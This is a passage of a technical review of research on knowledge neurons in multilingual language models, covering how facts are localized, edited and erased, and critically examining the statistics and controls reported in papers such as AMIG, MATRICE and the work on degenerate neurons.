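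Low locality also makes the erasure results hard to interpret. On LLaMA3, MATRICE scored 68.23 for reliability and 10.12 for locality. Cao and colleagues do not define the intended output for erasure, but if reliability here means that the old answer disappeared, the edit removed the target answer less often than it changed unrelated answers.

The published tables also contain irregularities. AMIG's average reliability is the same for erasure and replacement on three of the four models (47.40 on LLaMA2, 50.29 on LLaMA3 and 35.86 on m-BERT). The scores for individual languages differ between the two experiments, but their totals are identical on LLaMA2 and m-BERT and within 0.02 of each other on LLaMA3. Such agreement would be unusual for separate experiments, and the paper does not comment on it. In a later table, on learning new facts, several averages are half a point too high. For example,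 the average of 98.12 and 61.23 is 79.68, but the table has 80.18. These errors are small compared with MATRICE's lead of several points, although for Japanese on LLaMA3 they reverse the order of two weaker methods. The preprint record for *One Mind, Many Tongues* lists a single submission, on 26 November 2024, and no correction.

That later table reports an experiment in which Cao and colleagues trained the models on facts the models had gotten wrong. Training all of LLaMA3's parameters on English facts raised its accuracy on the new facts to 100%, but its accuracy on facts it had previously gotten right fell to 75.42%. Training only the parameters attached to MATRICE's neurons gave 98.26% and 86.39%, so the model learned almost as much and forgot less. Training those attached to the same number of random neurons gave 64.29% and 72.17%.

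They also doubled the activations of shared neurons for queries that the models had answered wrongly in Finnish, Hungarian, Japanese and Korean. In the best case they mention, this corrected 45% of LLaMA3's wrong answers for one relation in Finnish, compared with 28% for neurons found by AMIG. This suggests that LLaMA3 stores facts that it normally fails to output in Finnish. The method has limited use for improving answers because the attribution score measures a neuron's effect on the correct answer, so one must already know that answer to find the neurons.

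### Other editing methods built on shared neurons

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Knowledge Editing with Language-Agnostic Factual Neurons*, started from the same idea but located the neurons without gradients. For each language, they generated 30 paraphrases of a question, counted how often each neuron had a positive activation, and kept the neurons whose count exceeded a fraction of the highest count in the layer. They then intersected the sets across languages. In Llama 3.1 8B, the neurons shared by English and Chinese were most common around layer 12 of 32 and in the last layer, so this method finds many shared neurons in much earlier layers than AMIG does.

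The method learns numbers to add to the shared neurons' activations so that the model gives the new answer in every language. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and stores the numbers in a cache under the subject's name. When a query contains that name, the program retrieves the numbers and adds them. On edits made in both English and Chinese, Llama 3.1 8B gave exactly the new answer for 98.94% of English queries and 83.99% of Chinese queries. On a benchmark of 12 languages, the average over four measures was 71.00, compared with 52.24 for the best comparison method. Locality was 100% because queries about other subjects never trigger the cache. This is a practical advantage over MATRICE, but it comes from the lookup and doesn't measure how specific the neurons are.

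The choice of neurons made little difference. The average score for the English and Chinese edits was 74.91 with the shared neurons, 74.69 with the same number of random neurons in the same layers, and 74.85 with all neurons in those layers. Zhang and colleagues interpret the small drops as support for their way of locating neurons, but the best setting selected 67.9% of the neurons in each edited layer, so a random set of that size would include about two-thirds of the shared neurons. A random control at their 5% setting, where the method still scored 70.25, would have been more informative.

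*MEMLA* (2024) is a closer test of AMIG because it uses AMIG's intersection, on the 1.3-billion-parameter m-GPT. It trains two small additions to the weights, one restricted to a fact's shared neurons and the other to neurons specific to the language of the edit. When facts were edited in Chinese and tested across languages, the edits succeeded in 65.52% of cases. This fell to 61.20% without the shared-neuron addition and to 60.86% without the language-specific one. The shared neurons therefore help, but no more than the language-specific ones. The score for leaving related facts unchanged was about 10 in all three versions, as low as MATRICE's locality score.

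### Whether a fact's location determines where to edit

Checking a localization method by editing facts assumes that edits work best where the fact is stored. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this assumption on 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They located each fact with causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject's name to make the right answer much less probable, then restores the model's original internal values at a few neighboring layers and measures how much of the probability returns. For "The Space Needle is in the city of", noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring the values at certain layers recovers most of the lost probability, those layers carry information about the fact.

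The facts were then edited with ROME, one layer at a time. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice, edits worked slightly worse on facts that causal tracing had located there (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. Even in the variant of the task most similar to causal tracing, always editing the same early-to-middle layer worked better than editing the layer that tracing identified.

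Hase and colleagues count Dai and colleagues' suppression and enhancement tests as work that checks localization by editing. Such tests show that changing a component changes the behavior, but not that the component is necessary or that the same change would fail elsewhere. Hase and colleagues studied whole layers, not neurons, so their result does not directly refute AMIG. But random neurons also worked in Cao and Zhang's experiments, which is evidence of the same problem at the level of neurons. A successful edit through shared neurons is therefore weak evidence that the fact is stored there.

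Edits made only in English tend to fail in languages distant from English. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, measured how often an edit to Llama 3.1 8B made the new answer more probable than the old one. With AlphaEdit, a successor to ROME, the figure was 97% in English, 90% in German, 59% in Hindi, 58% in Chinese and 54% in Urdu.

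They traced the failure to two causes. Let $r_1$ be the change that an English edit makes to a layer's output, and $r_2$ the change that the Chinese query needs. Only a fraction $\alpha$ of $r_1$ reaches the Chinese query. The needed change also has a part in the same direction as the English one, $\gamma r_1$, and a part at right angles to it, $r_2^\perp$. Relative to the size of the English edit, the remaining error is

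$$\frac{\|r_2 - \alpha r_1\|^2}{\|r_1\|^2} = (\gamma - \alpha)^2 + \frac{\|r_2^\perp\|^2}{\|r_1\|^2}$$

For Chinese, with ROME at layer 20, the average values were $\alpha = 0.086$, $\gamma = 0.297$ and $\|r_2^\perp\|/\|r_1\| = 0.966$. The first term is about 0.04 and the second about 0.93. Even if the whole English edit reached the Chinese query, most of the needed change would be missing. This may be partly because the model has to produce a different word in Chinese.

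Verma and colleagues then trained the model to represent the same fact more similarly across languages. This raised $\alpha$ for Chinese to 0.579 but left the second part almost unchanged. ROME's success rate rose from 34% to 40% in Chinese but fell from 73% to 61% in German. They caution that these results do not rule out shared representations, because the layer where an edit works may not be the layer where the model retrieves the fact.

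### How far models share facts between languages

Research on larger sets of languages supports AMIG's claim that some neurons are shared across languages. In *Qualifying Knowledge and Knowledge Sharing in Multilingual Models*, Guerin et al. (2025) found knowledge neurons shared by up to all ten languages tested. Some of these neurons encode a particular entity, while others have several less clear roles. Guerin et al. conclude that models have a "partially unified" system for retrieving facts. In *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, Chen et al. (a different group from AMIG's) found that shared neurons become more numerous and more important as models develop, while neurons specific to one language lose influence.

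Shared neurons do not guarantee the same answers across languages, though. Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025), in *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, took English sentences from mLAMA, put the subject's name into another language and compared each model's top predictions for the two versions. The predictions agreed less when the other language used a different script or belonged to a different family, and larger models were only slightly more consistent. Consistency correlated moderately with the pattern of neuron attribution scores (0.40 to 0.71). Copying neuron activations from the all-English sentence made some models more consistent, but not the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

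The differences are larger for obscure facts. In *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) asked two open models released in 2025 783 difficult questions, each in 12 to 42 languages. GLM-4.5-Air answered 491 correctly in at least one language, but only 9 in every language. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the numbers were 425 and 6. Requiring a correct answer in up to 42 languages is strict, and some of the variation comes from wording or chance. As a check, they asked GLM-4.5-Air 250 of the questions in 11 English phrasings, and it answered 76 correctly in some phrasings but not others. When they used translations into 31 languages instead, it answered 158 correctly in some languages but not others.

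Both models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer has 128 small feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to 8 of them. For each question that a model answered correctly in some languages but not in others, Bandarkar and colleagues compared the routing in the two groups of languages. They selected up to 25 experts that the model used more in the successful languages, after excluding experts that many questions rely on. They also left out the first and last few layers, which they think deal mainly with the surface form of a language. Most of the shared neurons found with AMIG are in the last layers.

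Disabling the selected experts made 48.0% of GLM-4.5-Air's correct answers wrong, and 35.5% of Qwen3's. Disabling the experts selected for a different question did so in only about 7% of cases. For 69 of 381 questions, GLM-4.5-Air could no longer answer correctly in any language. This is better evidence for shared storage than the SR scores in AMIG's experiment because it measures whether answers change and has a control for specificity. However, the test reuses the answers used to select the experts, so the effect on a new language could be smaller.

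About half of the answers survived when experts were disabled, which Bandarkar and colleagues attribute partly to alternative routes through the model. Disabling experts was also much less effective for questions the model had answered correctly in more than 80% of languages. Making the router favor the selected experts did not help in languages where the model had failed. The researchers suggest that in those languages the earlier layers do not supply the features the experts need to retrieve the fact.

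## Finding and testing degenerate knowledge neurons

Suppressing the neurons found for a fact often fails to remove it, possibly because the model can express the fact through other neurons. AMIG's third procedure searches for such alternatives, which Chen and colleagues call degenerate knowledge neurons.

### Degeneracy and redundancy

The term "degenerate" comes from biology, and Chen and colleagues cite its use by Tononi, Sporns and Edelman (1999). *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks* explains that a system is redundant if it has several identical parts for the same function, and degenerate if parts with different structures can perform the same function. A second copy of a key is redundant, while a knife and a pair of scissors are degenerate for opening a parcel, since either will do but each also has other uses. Whitacre (2010) reports in *Degeneracy*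 that greater degeneracy always came with a large increase in complexity in the neural network models that Tononi and colleagues studied. The measure of complexity Tononi and colleagues used is low both when neurons fire independently and when their firing is strongly correlated.

For neurons in a language model to be degenerate, any one of them must be enough to express the fact, and each must also serve other facts. Deleting one would then leave the fact intact but could damage other facts. AMIG's algorithm tests only the first condition, so it would also accept neurons that are merely redundant.

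### The search for pairs

Let $\mathcal{N}$ be a fact's knowledge neurons, and $P(X)$ the probability of the correct answer when only the neurons $X$ among them are active. A group $d$ is degenerate if it meets two conditions:

$$P(\mathcal{N}) - P(\mathcal{N} \setminus S) \le T_{\text{low}} \quad \text{for every proper subset } S \text{ of } d$$

$$P(\mathcal{N}) - P(\mathcal{N} \setminus d) > T_{\text{high}}$$

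In words, suppressing some of the group changes little, but suppressing all of it changes a lot. Ten knowledge neurons have 1,024 subsets, and every additional neuron doubles that number. Chen and colleagues therefore consider only pairs, of which ten neurons have 45. Their algorithm has three steps:

1. Locate the fact's knowledge neurons.
2. Suppress each one alone, and keep those that lower the probability by no more than $T_{\text{low}}$.
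3. Suppress every pair of the remaining neurons, and keep the pairs that lower it by more than $T_{\text{high}}$.

Suppose the probability of "Dodoma" is 0.60, and the thresholds are 0.05 and 0.30. Suppressing neuron a lowers the probability to 0.59, and suppressing neuron b lowers it to 0.58. Both drops are below 0.05, so both neurons pass the second step. Suppressing them together lowers the probability to 0.20. This drop of 0.40 exceeds 0.30, so they form a degenerate pair.

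Because the search tests only pairs of neurons, it misses facts with more than one backup. If any one of three neurons is enough for a fact, suppressing two of them leaves the third active, so no pair passes the test.

AMIG selects knowledge neurons for their high attribution scores, which should indicate a large effect, yet the neurons that pass the second step have almost no effect when suppressed alone. This is possible because AMIG normalizes the scores within each layer. Some of the candidates may therefore never have mattered much to the fact, and only the third step can remove them.

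### What a passing pair can establish

Chen and colleagues conclude that the two neurons in such a pair store the same fact. A simple calculation, which is not in their paper, gives a reason for doubt. Models add up evidence for an answer on a scale closer to log-odds, $z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, than to probability. Suppose two neurons each add 3 to the log-odds of the correct answer, for a total of 6:

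| | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both active | 6 | 0.998 |
| One suppressed | 3 | 0.953 |
| Both suppressed | 0 | 0.500 |

With the same thresholds as before, this pair passes because probability changes little near 1. But neither neuron takes over from the other, since each adds 3 whether or not the other is active.

Addition cannot explain the Dodoma example, however. Suppressing a alone lowers the log-odds by only 0.04, and suppressing b alone lowers them by only 0.08. If these effects added up, suppressing both would leave a probability of 0.57, not 0.20. Comparing the joint change in log-odds with the sum of the separate changes would distinguish the two cases. Chen and colleagues do not report this comparison or the starting probabilities.

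Even if the neurons really do back each other up, that would not show that they store the fact. Balogh compares high-scoring neurons to highway signs, which affect where drivers go without storing the destinations. Two signs to the same city would pass the test for degeneracy if drivers needed only one of them.

Chen and colleagues also found degenerate pairs in BERT and GPT-2, which are English models, so the pairs don't require multilingual training. This addresses another possible explanation, that a multilingual model might store a fact once in English and once in Chinese, and a degenerate pair could be one neuron from each copy. The paper reports how the pairs are distributed across layers, but not how many facts have one or how often random pairs of neurons would pass the same test.

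### Using degenerate neurons to check facts

Chen and colleagues next tried to use the neurons to detect false statements. They made false facts by replacing the correct object with another from the same relation, such as Dodoma with Dar es Salaam. They split the queries for each relation into two parts and used the first to find degenerate neurons that recurred across facts. They then gave the model each query from the second part with a correct or incorrect object, and classified the statement as true if the average activation of these neurons exceeded a threshold. Because the neurons came from other facts in the same relation, the experiment tests whether they respond to correct statements of that type, not whether they can substitute for one another.

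In the comparison method, the model judged the statement directly. The metrics are precision ($P$, the share of accepted statements that are true), recall ($R$, the share of true statements accepted) and F1, which is $2PR/(P+R)$.

| | Model alone: precision | Model alone: recall | Model alone: F1 | Degenerate neurons: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, m-BERT | 0.222 | 0.986 | 0.362 | 0.541 |
| English, m-GPT | 0.010 | 1.000 | 0.021 | 0.433 |
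| Chinese, m-BERT | 0.010 | 1.000 | 0.020 | 0.654 |
| Chinese, m-GPT | 0.0002 | 1.000 | 0.0004 | 0.669 |
| English, BERT | 0.301 | 0.983 | 0.460 | 0.535 |
| English, GPT-2 | 0.010 | 1.000 | 0.021 | 0.415 |

The paper highlights a gain of 167,150% for m-GPT in Chinese, where F1 rose from 0.0004 to 0.669. Almost any working classifier would show an enormous percentage gain over a score so close to zero. If half the statements were true, accepting all of them would give a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.667. Only one of the six results with degenerate neurons is higher than that, by 0.002.

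That benchmark applies only to a balanced set, though, and the paper does not give the proportion of true statements. The procedure suggests one false statement for each true one, but some results rule this out. For English facts in m-GPT, the degenerate neurons had a precision of 0.311 and a recall of 0.709. For every 100 true statements in the set, these figures correspond to accepting about 71 true statements and 157 false ones, so the set must have contained more false statements than true ones.

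The scores for the models alone imply even greater imbalance. In Chinese, m-GPT's precision of 0.0002 at full recall requires about 5,000 false statements for every true one. The degenerate neurons' recall of 0.511 and their F1 together imply a precision of about 0.97. With that many false statements in the set, they would have accepted only about three in a million of them while missing almost half of the true ones. More likely, the two methods were scored on different sets or in different ways, so the gain means little.

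### Groups of any size

The same team removed the restriction to pairs in a preprint by Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *The Da Vinci Code of Large Pre-trained Language Models*. A revised version by Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Cracking Factual Knowledge*, appeared at the ACL conference. They start from the knowledge neurons that AMIG finds and look for groups, each of which can express the fact alone. Their method, Neuronal Topology Clustering, assumes that closely connected neurons are more likely to work together. It defines the distance between neurons A and B in adjacent layers as

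$$d_{AB} = \frac{1}{|w_{AB}|}$$

where $w_{AB}$ is the weight of the connection between them. For neurons further apart, it adds up the distances along the shortest path through other knowledge neurons. Neurons in the same layer are infinitely far apart, although a neuron in another layer can link them.

The method then raises a distance threshold from zero and joins neurons once the threshold reaches the distance between them. Suppose a and b have a connection weight of 0.5, b and c have one of 0.25, and the strongest connection from d to any of them is 0.1. The distances are 2, 4 and 10. The cluster {a, b} forms at 2 and lasts until c joins at 4, while {a, b, c} lasts from 4 until d joins at 10. The method keeps clusters that last more than half as long as the longest-lasting one. Leaving aside the final cluster of all four neurons, it keeps {a, b, c} and drops {a, b}. A second filter keeps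 only the clusters that give the correct answer a probability of at least 0.3 when active.

The connection weight is harder to interpret than this example suggests, because neurons in different transformer blocks have no direct connection. Each neuron adds its value vector to the token's vector, which later neurons take as input. One could estimate a connection by multiplying one neuron's value vector by another's key vector, but the paper does not explain how it calculates $w_{AB}$. The token's vector also passes from block to block, so a neuron can affect distant layers without going through the knowledge neurons in between. The published version acknowledges several simplifications. The distance ignores the sign of a weight, so it treats a connection that strengthens another neuron's activation like one that weakens it. Adding distances may misrepresent how information travels, and the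 method includes only knowledge neurons.

In the preprint's test on GPT-2, suppressing one of two groups lowered the probability of the answer by 7.9% on average, while suppressing both lowered it by 53%. For AMIG's pairs, suppressing one neuron raised the probability by 0.8%, and suppressing both lowered it by only 0.9%. AMIG's algorithm is supposed to select pairs whose joint suppression has a large effect, so this is a poor result. Its threshold for a large effect must have been very low, or the test conditions different from those used to select the pairs.

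The published version turns these drops into a degeneracy score. If $\Delta_k$ is the relative drop after suppressing $k$ of $n$ groups, the score is

$$\frac{\big|\Delta_n - \text{mean}(\Delta_1,\dots,\Delta_{n-1})\big|}{\text{standard deviation}(\Delta_1,\dots,\Delta_{n-1})}$$

Drops of 10%, 12% and 50% give a score of (50 − 11)/1 = 39. Drops of 6%, 16% and 50% have the same mean before the final jump but a standard deviation of 5, so their score is 7.8. With two groups there is no standard deviation to calculate, and the score is $|\Delta_2 - \Delta_1|$.

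| | AMIG pairs | New method, two groups | New method, average over all numbers of groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.68 | 45.10 | 26.82 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 2.98 | 12.80 | 11.63 |

The fairest comparison with AMIG is for two groups, since the overall average mixes differences with ratios. The new method does clearly better there, perhaps partly because its groups can contain more neurons. Its advantage over other clustering methods is less consistent. On LLaMA2 with two groups, hierarchical clustering (15.66) and K-means (13.30) both outscored the new method. With three groups, the new method scored 17.31 and the best of the others scored 8.73.

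Some of the method's advantage may also come from the second filter, which selects groups that can express the fact on their own. This is close to what the score measures, and the other clustering methods appear not to have had such a filter. Applying the filter to every method would show how much the connection weights contribute. The method also beat K-means on French facts, averaging 11.38 against 5.30.

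The preprint also argued, in line with Tononi and colleagues, that degeneracy increases with a model's complexity. It compared only two models, equated complexity with the number of parameters, and inferred degeneracy from performance on tasks that used the neurons. The published version omits this argument and reports higher degeneracy scores for the smaller model.

### Learning new facts and handling errors

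To test whether these neurons help a model learn, Chen and colleagues used 3,334 facts with both 2018 and 2019 entries. They first taught the models the 2018 answers, then trained them on invented answers for 2019, written as short prose passages. When they trained all parameters, about 80% of the degenerate neurons in GPT-2 and 82% of those in LLaMA2 were among the neurons that changed most. The figures were 61% and 52% for other knowledge neurons, and 3% and 0.6% for random neurons.

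They then trained only selected neurons. The accuracies for LLaMA2 were:

| Neurons trained | New facts | Old facts | New facts, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degenerate | 68.21% | 62.88% | 59.85% |
| Other knowledge neurons | 64.71% | 60.77% | 51.86% |
| Random | 47.98% | 48.04% | 41.04% |
| All | 69.18% | 35.71% | 59.92% |

Training only the degenerate neurons taught the model almost as much as training all parameters and preserved far more of the old answers. Part of that benefit comes from changing fewer parameters, since training random neurons also preserved more than full training. Training degenerate neurons worked only slightly better than training other knowledge neurons, except on paraphrases, where GPT-2 scored 51.06% with degenerate neurons and 31.91% with the others.

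To test the effect of input errors, Chen and colleagues replaced, added or deleted a token in each query. The models normally gave the correct answer only a slightly lower probability on the damaged queries than on the intact ones. Suppressing the degenerate neurons widened the gap to roughly 30–50%, more than suppressing other knowledge neurons did. Doubling the activations or connection weights of the degenerate neurons corrected 2–15% of GPT-2's wrong answers to damaged queries and 13–20% of LLaMA2's, depending on the type of error. According to the published version, this test used relatively few queries.

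In the preprint, suppressing the degenerate neurons made the correct answer to intact queries more probable. This is hard to reconcile with the definition of degeneracy, which implies that suppressing every group should make the model unable to express the fact. The wider gap between intact and damaged queries may therefore come partly from better performance on the intact ones.

The preprint also repeated the fact-checking experiment with ordinary knowledge neurons for comparison. With neurons taken from other facts in the relation, degenerate neurons had an F1 of 0.508 on GPT-2 and 0.502 on LLaMA2, against 0.500 and 0.468 for knowledge neurons. When Chen and colleagues located the neurons using each query's own correct answer, the lead was slightly larger, at 0.667 to 0.618 on GPT-2 and 0.682 to 0.643 on LLaMA2. However, degenerate neurons had lower precision in both models, so their higher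 F1 came from accepting more statements. These small differences suggest that most of the fact-checking ability in the AMIG experiment did not depend on degeneracy. The published version omits this comparison.

### Consequences for erasing facts

Suppressing one group of neurons does not erase a degenerate fact. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical model in which two groups of neurons both express the fact that Delta is the dominant variant of COVID-19. The first group is also used for the fact that Beijing is China's capital, and the second for the fact that Washington is the capital of the United States. Suppressing only the first group would preserve "Delta" but could remove "Beijing". Suppressing both would remove "Delta" and could also remove both capitals.

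Incomplete searches make this problem worse. An editor who finds and suppresses only two of three groups can leave the fact in place. Testing the model immediately afterward should reveal this, but only if the test includes other phrasings of the query, since the remaining group might respond to a paraphrase and not to the original.

The low locality of edits through shared neurons is consistent with degeneracy, but it could also result from a search that selected too many general-purpose neurons. Distinguishing these explanations would require suppressing each group alone and measuring which other facts are affected. Neither the AMIG paper nor its successor reports such a test. If the groups are merely redundant, an editor could suppress all of them without harming other facts, but if they are degenerate, erasing the fact would require changing each group's contribution to that answer while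 preserving its contribution to others.
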